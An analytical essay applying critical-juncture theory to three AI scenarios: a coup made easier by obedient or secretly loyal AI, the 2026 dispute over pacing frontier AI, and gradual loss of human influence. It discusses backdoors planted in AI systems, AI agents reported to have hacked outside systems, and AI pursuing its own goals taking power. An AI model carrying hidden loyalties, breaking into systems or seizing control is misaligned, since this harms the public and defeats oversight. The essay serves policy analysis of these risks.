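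MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that each advance will be so modest that people never agree something serious has begun. They suggest choosing a trigger in advance, such as when AI has automated half of machine-learning researchers' work. That would give governments a definite point at which to decide what happens next. If work at AL4 counted as automated, and the share of Anthropic's work at that level kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, the company would pass the halfway mark around February 2027. Before relying on such a trigger, a government would need someone other than Anthropic's own models to rate the work.

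## A seizure of power with the help of AI

A coup comes closer to the textbook critical juncture than anything in the automation of AI research. It is short, few people decide it, and it can change who governs a country for decades. On 11 September 1973 the Chilean armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende, ending what *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) counts as 46 years of democratic rule. Allende's coalition had won 44 per cent of the vote six months earlier, up from 36 per cent in 1970, but this support could not keep him in office once the military had turned against him. General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship lasted sixteen and a half years, about 6,000 times as long as the one-day coup. This ratio, the temporal leverage, is 144 for January 1933 in Germany.

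The figure overstates the importance of the day of the coup. General Carlos Prats, an army commander who opposed military intervention in politics, resigned nineteen days earlier, and Allende replaced him with Pinochet, whom he thought loyal. If the juncture began with that appointment, the leverage falls to about 300.

Nobody is known to have taken over a state by using AI in place of human conspirators, so the case for treating such a takeover as a critical juncture is a forecast. The rules by which people gain and lose control of a government are at stake.

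### Why rulers need other people

Rulers need soldiers and officials to guard the ministries, collect taxes and patrol the streets, and these people can refuse. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Officers later testified that they had been ordered to drag legislators out and had not done so. The 190 legislators who got into the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after declaring it.

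People refuse to help seize power for selfish reasons as well as principled ones. A colonel may stay in barracks because he expects the plot to fail and does not want to be executed for joining it. Workers are another check on a seizure of power, as long as a strike can stop the economy.

This dependence on other people continues after a coup has succeeded. When Pinochet lost a referendum on his rule in 1988, the head of the air force told reporters before the government had admitted it, and the other commanders refused to give Pinochet emergency powers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contrasts people like these, who can abandon or overthrow a leader, with automated armies and bureaucracies built to be loyal. AI good enough to do such people's jobs would be the permissive condition for this kind of coup. It would only have to replace enough of them that the rest could not stop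 the coup by refusing to cooperate.

### Fifty people and five

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a plot needs 50 people, any one of whom could stop it by refusing, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all of them comply is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

If AI takes over the work of 45 of them, the chance that the other five all comply is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, even though each of the five is still as likely to refuse as before.

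Real refusals are correlated, because soldiers hear the same broadcasts, watch other units and often join whichever side seems to be winning. One refusal can set off many others, but if everyone expects the coup to succeed, there may be none. In each row of this table, a person's average chance of refusing is still 5 per cent, but in the lower rows that chance varies with a shared mood.

| Each person's chance of refusing | All 50 comply | All 5 comply |
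|---|---|---|
| Always 5%, independently | 8% | 77% |
| 1% on half of occasions, 9% on the other half | 31% | 79% |
| 50% on one occasion in ten, otherwise zero | 90% | 90% |

In the bottom row, replacing 45 people makes almost no difference, because 50 officers who all think alike offer little more protection than five. The first row therefore overstates what many armies would lose by automating. Plotters can also survive some refusals, for example by replacing a reluctant colonel, which is another reason 8 per cent is probably too low.

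AI soldiers could be more alike than the soldiers of any human army. Copies of one model tend to respond in the same way to the same order, so if there is a 5 per cent chance that the model's training would make it refuse, there is roughly a 95 per cent chance that every copy complies, whether there are ten or ten thousand. This uniformity could also work against a coup, because if developers managed to train a model that reliably refused to help anyone seize power, all of its copies would refuse.

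### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. In one scenario, a head of state or a military commander replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader. Each replacement might look like an ordinary way to save money or react faster, and the leader need not be planning a coup at the time. An AI system built simply to obey its commander would lack the reasons human officers have to hesitate over a criminal order, such as their oath to a constitution and the risk of prison.

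The loyalty could also be secret. Someone inside an AI company might train systems that behave normally and pass their tests but would serve that person in a crisis. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a hidden behaviour planted in a language model can survive later safety training. The behaviour, tested in a laboratory, was far simpler than a plan to take over a state, but the result suggests that ordinary testing might miss a hidden loyalty.

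Davidson and colleagues' remaining worry is that a few people in a company or a government might have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design. They might then use it to gain power until nobody could stop them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that companies could acquire some of these capabilities for internal use without the democratic checks that apply to a state's intelligence services. It adds that a company could gain power over a government unintentionally, if the government came to depend on the company's AI for critical operations.

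A president is well placed to demand open loyalty from AI systems, whereas a secret loyalty is more likely to come from someone who builds them. This makes good rules hard to write, because a rule that protects the government from a company can remove one of the company's means of resisting the government.

### Who may give the orders

By the time anyone attempted such a coup, earlier decisions would have settled whose orders the AI systems accept, which orders they refuse, and who can inspect or change the systems. The US government is making some of these decisions now, in contracts and procurement rules.

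In March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. A federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one on 25 September, The Straits Times reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. In August a San Francisco judge had ruled for the company in a parallel case under a different law.

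The appeals court's majority worried that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training, so that a defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the law to counter threats such as foreign sabotage, and that it did not cover an American company that openly built safety limits into its product. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, welcomed the ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

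President Trump had made a similar principle official policy in June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told agencies to ensure that no company could disable AI that American forces rely on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but can grant waivers of up to a year.

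This is a reasonable defence against a company that wants to extort concessions from an army, and it should make some secret loyalties harder to use. It offers much less protection against a president who wants obedient systems. Trump's memorandum defines the chain of command as a line of authority that serves "a lawful objective", and it requires military AI to follow the law, but it has no rule for what a system should do when the person at the top gives an unlawful order. If the supplier cannot build the system to refuse such an order, and there are fewer soldiers who could refuse it, somebody else has to be able to stop it.

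It is unclear who would supervise the military's use of AI in a coup from the top. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that Trump made the military chain of command accountable for AI instead of outside regulators, so the plotters would be supervising themselves. Congress has some oversight. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* deals with notification when the Pentagon waives its directive on autonomous weapons. Trump gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update that directive, but it does not appear to have published a new version.

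Other decisions affect how many people are involved in carrying out an order. In April the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon says its AI does not currently select or strike targets by itself, and that a human is always involved in critical decisions.

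Hegseth also wants to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials plan to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. They say the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the legislation they want. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) that the president can create the command himself and notify Congress within 60 days, though some of the command's planned budget and purchasing powers may need legislation.

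None of this is evidence that anyone is planning a coup, and Greenberg Traurig expects the existing services to keep most of the money and purchasing. But officials are deciding who will command the machines while thinking mainly about speed, cost and China. Allende, too, was choosing an army commander when he appointed Pinochet, who then overthrew him.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies set rules against misuse, let others audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access to their best models widely. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted model cannot control all of them. American policy already favours several suppliers. According to an analysis from Fudan University, a side effect is that no single company can enforce its own limits on military use. A government that wants both several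 suppliers and limits on military use would have to put the limits into law or into every contract.

### The rules compared with the coup

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a one-in-ten chance of somebody in power attempting a coup in the next twenty years. If the plot needs only five people, it succeeds 77 per cent of the time, and if it needs 50, it succeeds 8 per cent of the time. Rules that keep 50 people involved would cut the overall chance of a successful coup by about seven percentage points, from 7.7 per cent to 0.8 per cent. The people involved on the day of a coup could move the probability much further, most of the way from zero to 100 per cent.

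By Capoccia and Kelemen's measures, the coup is therefore much more critical than the debate over the rules. If a dictatorship followed, historians would be right to explain it mainly by the coup. But once AI had replaced the soldiers, hardly anyone except the plotters could affect the result that day. While the rules are still under discussion, legislators, judges, engineers and procurement officials all have some influence. The rules also apply to every later leader who might be tempted to seize power, so anyone who wants to prevent a coup can probably do more by working on the rules.

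So far the rules are easy to rewrite. Trump's memorandum replaced one that President Biden had approved in 2024, and it requires a yearly review of the autonomous-weapons directive. The critical juncture would end if the armed forces came to depend on systems controlled by one office, and whoever held that office could block any change to those systems.

### What could stop or undo it

A plotter gains little advantage from AI that is only slightly better than that of the courts, the other armed services and foreign governments. Competition among the leading AI companies therefore gives some protection, since their models are close in ability. However, the protection also depends on whether the rivals' AI controls anything that can resist force, since a legislature cannot stop a column of armed drones with a chatbot, even an excellent one. A lead could also grow if AI sped up the economy,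 because one country could then outgrow another in much less time, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes.

Institutions can also adapt. Armies have long required two people to launch nuclear weapons, and they could require several officials from different branches of government to approve any use of AI forces at home. The main danger is that an army can buy new systems faster than a legislature can agree on how to supervise them. Adaptation also does not always strengthen checks, as when the Pentagon responded to Claude's refusals by excluding Claude.

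Many coups fail quickly or lead to short-lived governments. The hardliners who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 gave up after three days. Successful plotters also show others how to do it. Argentina's armed forces overthrew governments in 1930, 1943, 1955, 1962, 1966 and 1976. In 1990, the political scientists John Londregan and Keith Poole found that a coup makes further coups in the same country considerably more likely. A general who took office by force has no better claim to it than another general with his own troops.

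AI could break that cycle if every armed system obeyed the ruler and no general had troops of his own. But it would also give hackers a new way to seize power, because an attacker who broke into those systems could take control of the army, not just disable it.

To turn a successful coup into lock-in, a plotter would also need AI systems that stayed loyal through every upgrade and foreign states that were unable or unwilling to overthrow the regime. Someone would have to inherit command too, since a system that obeys one named person has no obvious master when that person dies. Chile's regime ended long before Pinochet died, when his fellow commanders would not help him stay in power. A government that no longer needed such commanders would have removed one common way for dictatorships to end, though how long AI could enforce its rule is a separate question. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025)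 lists preventing autocracy first among the ways of keeping options open in a world with AGI.

The plotters would also have to keep control of the AI. A commenter on the online version of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that anyone who seizes power this way has to trust the AI to do it and cannot easily use people to keep it in check. If the systems had goals of their own, the coup would give them an excellent opportunity to take power themselves. They would then be in charge instead of the plotters, and that might be very hard to undo.

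## The 2026 dispute over pacing frontier AI: an open juncture, a near miss or neither

Rules to prevent a coup, or to stop a faulty model from training its successor, take time to write and test. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up, and a public argument began about how to slow AI development. The unit of analysis is who sets the pace of frontier AI, and under what outside checks. At the start of the year each company set its own pace.

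The dispute was still going on in early December 2026, so any verdict on it may look as mistaken in a few years as many verdicts on the pandemic do now.

### From a dropped pledge to a voluntary accord

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other organisations' systems. In late July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government for ways to slow AI down if that became necessary (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

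Anthropic's Dario Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. He now thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

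He proposed three steps. Each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and those countries' governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to letting evaluators in, and OpenAI later did the same.

Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) said the day "may go down as the day AI changed". Two days later, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) asked whether it was a turning point, since other forces were still pushing for speed. Later that month OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models.

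On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. The six companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it provides for no common auditor or testing method, so each company can apparently choose its own.

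A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the two governments to share ways of testing models and to warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in China in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

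### Two proposals on one day

In November the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it. A government agency or a licensed outsider would test it, and independent evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The authorities could block the training or release of a model that posed unacceptable risks or fell short of the safety standard for its level of ability.

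Amodei also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which it may still use the model for safety research. If a company finished a new model every 120 days, it could use each model to work on the next for 106 days with a 14-day wait, but for only 30 with a 90-day wait. It could keep using the previous model throughout.

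Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay and that the company would wait longer if its safeguards were not good enough by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI followed Amodei a few hours later with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" that would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI suggested setting the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Better models have lower perplexity, and a model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in four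 has a perplexity of 4.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The larger difference between the proposals is who would decide. OpenAI wants the companies to agree among themselves, while Amodei wants the decision made by law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman do not say who would check that the companies complied or what would happen if they didn't.

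Their plan may need the government's help anyway, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei had warned in September that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging".

### What loosened, and who pushed which way

The summer's incidents and the companies' own warnings are the most plausible permissive conditions. Before them, a politician who wanted to slow AI down had to overrule the people who knew most about it. By the end of November, several of those people were asking for limits, and Republicans had lost the majorities under which federal legislation had stalled.

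Trump still opposes binding limits. VOA quotes him as rejecting "any form of globalist regulation", but he also said "we have to be careful". His vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

Companies that delay also lose ground to competitors. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it by waiting six weeks.

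Investors have not reacted badly to the delay so far. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market listing in history, and its shares rose on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's rise is weak evidence, especially as the shares were recovering from a fall the week before. The company had warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, and in the same month it released two new frontier models, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

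Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than either company, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the bill and reports criticism from safety experts that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first.

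### Would companies keep a promise to slow down?

OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it does not know whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Whether better information about rivals would solve this problem depends on what a company could gain by cheating.

Suppose there are two companies, and each values the outcomes as follows. All the numbers are invented.

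| | Other company slows down | Other company races |
|---|---|---|
| This company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| This company races, small gain from cheating | 2.5 | 2 |
| This company races, large gain from cheating | 4 | 2 |

If the gain from cheating is small, each company would rather slow down together than race, but fears being the only one to do so. Let *p* be the chance that the other company slows down. Slowing down is worth 3*p*, and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing down is the better choice if *p* is at least 0.8, so evaluators could get both companies to slow down by making each 80 per cent sure that the other will, without a regulator having to punish anyone.

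If the gain is large, a company does better by racing no matter what it expects the other to do, and even perfect information won't change that. A penalty of more than 2 for racing would make slowing down the better choice in every case. Altman and Brockman's complaint fits the case where the gain is small, while Amodei's view that only a law can make every company comply fits the case where it is large.

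The pauses suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic value a slower pace enough to accept some losses alone. They are poor evidence about what either company would do if a rival were about to overtake it, or about companies that have not paused. The evaluators may also be unable to provide 80 per cent confidence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that companies have given evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't get around.

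### Was a binding law narrowly rejected?

Capoccia treats a change as a near miss when the people in charge considered and narrowly rejected it, as with the larger child tax credit in 2021.

In September 2026 a binding law was possible in principle, since Amodei had asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company and Trump's party controlled both chambers of Congress. But nobody with the power to pass such a law seems to have come close to doing so. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Republicans had followed Trump in dismissing calls for regulation. The White House was also moving further away from a binding law. In June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. By September he preferred what he called "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's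 *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The episode therefore fails Capoccia's test, because a binding law was not narrowly rejected.

A bill in 2027 would be a much better candidate. Trump could veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, so its supporters would need either his signature or many Republican votes. They could also attach it to a bill he would find hard to refuse. Legislators are already trying this with three bills on exports of chips and other technology, which they want to include in a defence bill that has to pass before the end of 2026.

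Elsewhere, Capoccia argues that people who control the timing of a reform can channel, delay or prevent it. Trump has some of this control. On 4 October he set up a Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February. Congressional allies who want to delay a bill can reasonably ask to see the report first, and then for time to see whether the accord works.

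Capoccia cites research by Nichols and Myers, who found that when an American president misses an opportunity to build a new political order, the change may still come later, but much more slowly. In AI, a slow reform could arrive after the decisions it was meant to govern. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

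A new federal law could also weaken checks on AI companies if it overrode stricter state laws. In 2025 some politicians tried to bar states from regulating AI while offering no federal rules instead. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want a federal law on frontier safety to set a minimum that states can exceed. Companies that dislike the state laws have a reason to support a weak federal one, so passing a bill would not by itself show that outside checks had become stronger.

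### If the accord had been binding

Several binding laws already exist outside Congress. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage serious risks, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. None of these laws sets a pace for development, but they help in judging what a binding accord might have achieved.

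Under the rules for counterfactuals, the imagined change should be small. For Congress to have passed a law in September, its leaders would have needed quite different views. It is easier to imagine Trump making the accord's four promises a condition of selling AI to the federal government, since he had already used purchasing rules to stop suppliers from disabling military AI.

That condition probably would not have lasted long unchanged. Trump or his successor could have dropped it as easily as Trump replaced President Biden's memorandum on military AI. It would also have let each company set its own pace of development, because a company with an auditor, a safety team and a board committee can still train models as fast as it likes. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the companies had promised to adopt the controls whether or not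 a law required them, so the condition would have mattered mainly to a company that broke that promise.

Even a short-lived rule might have given some people a reason to defend it. Auditors would have learned what to look for, and companies that had paid for audits would have wanted their rivals to pay too. But a voluntary accord could have some of the same effects. Courts often consider industry norms when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, so a developer that skipped an audit its competitors accepted might find it harder to defend itself in a lawsuit.

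The EU's AI Act is another reason not to assume that binding rules will last. The Act took more than three years to pass, and CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* warned that it would be hard to amend and might commit institutions to the wrong path. Yet in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

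On this evidence, making the voluntary accord binding would not have changed much. A law that let an agency stop a company from training a model would change much more, because the agency would then share control over the pace.

### A founding moment or ordinary politics

People who see 2026 as the founding of AI oversight can point to how much the companies changed their positions. In February Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause, and nine months later its chief executive asked for a law that would let the government stop its training. Six companies accepted outside auditors in principle. CFG had suggested that serious international cooperation might become possible only after serious incidents. Within months of the attack on Hugging Face, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting such incidents.

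The case for calling this ordinary politics is that people have already revisited several of these decisions. Anthropic gave up a pledge to pause and then chose to delay a model. Trump moved from government testing to self-policing within four months, and he could move back. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to pause, so either could end its pause without asking anyone. In early December, as in January, each company set its own pace.

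The record so far fits ordinary politics better than the founding reading, which is mostly a forecast about 2027. The forecast is reasonable, since people who want a law can now try again in a friendlier Congress, but the law would also have to last. Suppose the juncture opened in July 2026 and closes when the new Congress ends in January 2029, two and a half years later. A law that survived until the middle of 2031 would have lasted only another two and a half years after the juncture closed, which is too short to support the founding reading.

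Several later facts would help to decide between the two readings.

| What to watch | Evidence of a founding moment | Evidence of ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | An outside evaluator objects and Anthropic waits | Anthropic alone decides when to start |
| Legislation in 2027 | An agency gains the power to stop training, and uses it | Congress requires only reports, or passes nothing |
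| A year without serious incidents | Evaluators keep or extend their access | Companies quietly reduce it |
| A government that dislikes the checks | It tries to remove them and fails | It removes them with little resistance |

A narrow defeat in 2027 would make the period a near miss if the old arrangement then held. The defeat would be ordinary if Congress tried again two years later with the same chance of success. It would be more serious if companies had meanwhile handed so much of their research to AI that evaluators could no longer tell what a delay was for, or whether a company was complying with it.

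Anthropic's decision on pretraining will probably come first, but it will be hard to interpret. If the company starts in January, the reason may be that its safeguards have improved or that it decided it could not wait any longer. Outsiders could tell which only if the evaluators had seen enough to judge and were free to publish what they found.

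## Gradual loss of human influence: lock-in without a decisive moment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future without any single decision to stage a coup, pass a federal law or write a model's specification. AI improves a little at a time, and companies, governments and households each find reasons to rely on it more, until people can no longer change what the economy or the state does. This doesn't require any AI system to plot against people. If this is right, lock-in could happen without a critical juncture, and people who wait for one before acting would act too late.

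### Three systems that need people

Kulveit and colleagues think two things keep the economy, culture and the state serving people fairly well. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company. The systems also cannot run without people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, so the economy consists largely of people making things for one another. If wages fell because AI did most of the work, companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Culture also depends on people, who must believe ideas and pass them on. An ideology that ruins its followers usually dies out for lack of them, but AI systems that write and recommend material could keep it in circulation. The state depends on clerks as well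 as taxpayers and soldiers, and a clerk who sees that a rule would have an absurd result can often find a way round it.

The systems may fail to correct each other, because fixing a problem in one can move it to another. If the government taxes AI companies to replace lost wages, citizens come to depend on its payments at the same time as it stops needing their taxes. Voters might then demand more direct control over the government. More direct control would give more power to whoever shapes public opinion, which by then could be AI-run media.

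People might be richer than ever while this happened. Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder version with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are flourishing in some ways but who have little influence over the states they live in. In the severe version, AI operations outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

Each step is plausible, but the paper gives no probability or date for the whole sequence. It also does not identify the thresholds beyond which people could not recover their influence.

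### Change without a crisis

Long before the debate about AI, political scientists noticed that institutions can change a great deal in quiet times. Kathleen Thelen, Wolfgang Streeck and Jacob Hacker helped name three ways this happens. Capoccia and Kelemen acknowledge all three as alternatives to their own model, in which short junctures interrupt long periods of stability.

Layering means adding a new arrangement without removing the old one. In the 1970s the US Congress created tax-favoured private retirement accounts and left Social Security, the public pension, in place. As the accounts grew, better-paid workers had less reason to care about the public pension. A benefits office could likewise add an AI system that settles simple claims in minutes. The office would still have human caseworkers, but most applicants would choose the faster option, and the caseworkers' budget would shrink.

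Drift happens when a rule stays the same while the world around it changes. Congress last made major changes to the law on private-sector unions in 1959. Since then, jobs have moved to industries where unions find it hard to organise, and employers have learned to delay union votes. Membership has fallen from about a third of private-sector employees in the 1950s to about 6 per cent. AI could cause similar drift in a law that requires an official to approve every refusal of a benefit. An official who handles 40 cases in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If AI prepares 960 cases a day, the official has 30 seconds for each, even though the law hasn't changed.

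In conversion, people turn an existing institution to a new purpose. In 1897 Germany's conservative government gave craft associations authority over apprenticeships, partly to strengthen small masters against the socialist workers' movement. Thelen has traced how unions later came to help run the training system that grew from this law. Officials could likewise convert an appeals board by choosing its cases for their value in training an AI system. The board would still hear appeals, but correcting injustices would no longer be its main purpose.

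Researchers who look only for dramatic reforms can miss these gradual changes. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) found that most American social programmes had survived attempts to cut them, yet protected people less completely as the risks they faced changed. *Ideas and Institutional Change in Social Security* (Béland, 2007) applies all three concepts to the public pension.

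Farrell (2005), in *Layering and Drift*, notes that abolishing a programme in the United States is extremely difficult because so many people can block a bill. The same obstacles make it hard to update a programme, so its opponents can often wait for it to become outdated. This drift can also create opposition. Galvin and Hacker argue that it produces new interests and alliances, which respond to the damage but are heavily constrained by it. Labour groups, for instance, have turned to state and city laws on pay, partly because they could not get a new federal law on unions.

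### Why a tipping point is not a juncture

A slow process can still end suddenly. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes harms from AI that gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes gradual loss of control similarly.

Capoccia and Kelemen call the point at which a slowly growing cause passes a threshold a tipping point. They don't consider it a critical juncture, because the outcome had been growing steadily more likely. They accept that somebody might have prevented the outcome at the last moment. But there was no short period in which people's choices mattered much more than before, and if one event had not triggered the outcome, another probably would have.

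When people lose influence gradually, an early reform can delay lock-in much longer than a late one. Suppose AI makes 5 per cent of a government's decisions, the share grows by 15 per cent a year, and people can no longer reverse the trend once AI's share passes half. AI would reach that threshold in about sixteen and a half years. Returning one percentage point of the decisions to people immediately would delay this by 19 months, but the same reform would delay it by only two months if it came when AI made 40 per cent of the decisions.

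In this example, leverage is greatest at the start and falls smoothly, so no year stands out from those before and after it, as a juncture would. It is best to act as early as possible, but early reformers know less about which decisions matter, and returning one point out of five may be politically harder than returning one out of forty. If AI's share instead grew by the same number of points each year, the reform would cause the same delay whenever it came.

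### A model of dependence on AI

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to calculate where such a threshold might be. They model skill rather than political influence, on three assumptions: people need some skill to gain more, they learn only from tasks they do themselves, and they forget what they do not use. If H is people's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks they hand to AI, then in each time step skill changes by

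α × (H + 0.01) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − β × H × D

The first part is learning and the second is forgetting, and α and β set their speeds. If both are 0.05, people with a skill of 0.8 gain about 0.003 per step if they delegate a tenth of their tasks, but lose about 0.016 if they delegate half. People also delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate. As they lose skill, they therefore delegate more, which makes them lose more skill.

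Park and colleagues simulated 100 people using AI at different levels of ability. The people's average skill stayed above 0.8 as long as the AI's ability was below 0.8, but settled at 0.59 when the AI's ability was 0.85 and at 0.16 when it was 0.9. They put the threshold for this decline at about 0.85. However, the threshold appears only when the simulation includes random variation. In the equations without that variation, a fully skilled population that delegates nothing is stable until the AI's ability reaches 1, so the threshold may depend on how much variation they added.

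The evidence that people lose skills they delegate is fairly good. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower than others on a later exam without it, but students whose version gave hints instead of answers did not. Experienced doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies for 12 weeks found growths 21 per cent less often when they worked without it. Park and colleagues used studies like these to set the rate of forgetting in four fields, but they adjusted one number to match one result in each field, which guaranteed a good fit.

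Park and colleagues also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and it matched the scores closely. But the technology in that test was the internet, and the data end in the year ChatGPT appeared, so the fit is weak evidence about AI. They acknowledge that it does not establish causation, and that existing evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold, which nobody has observed.

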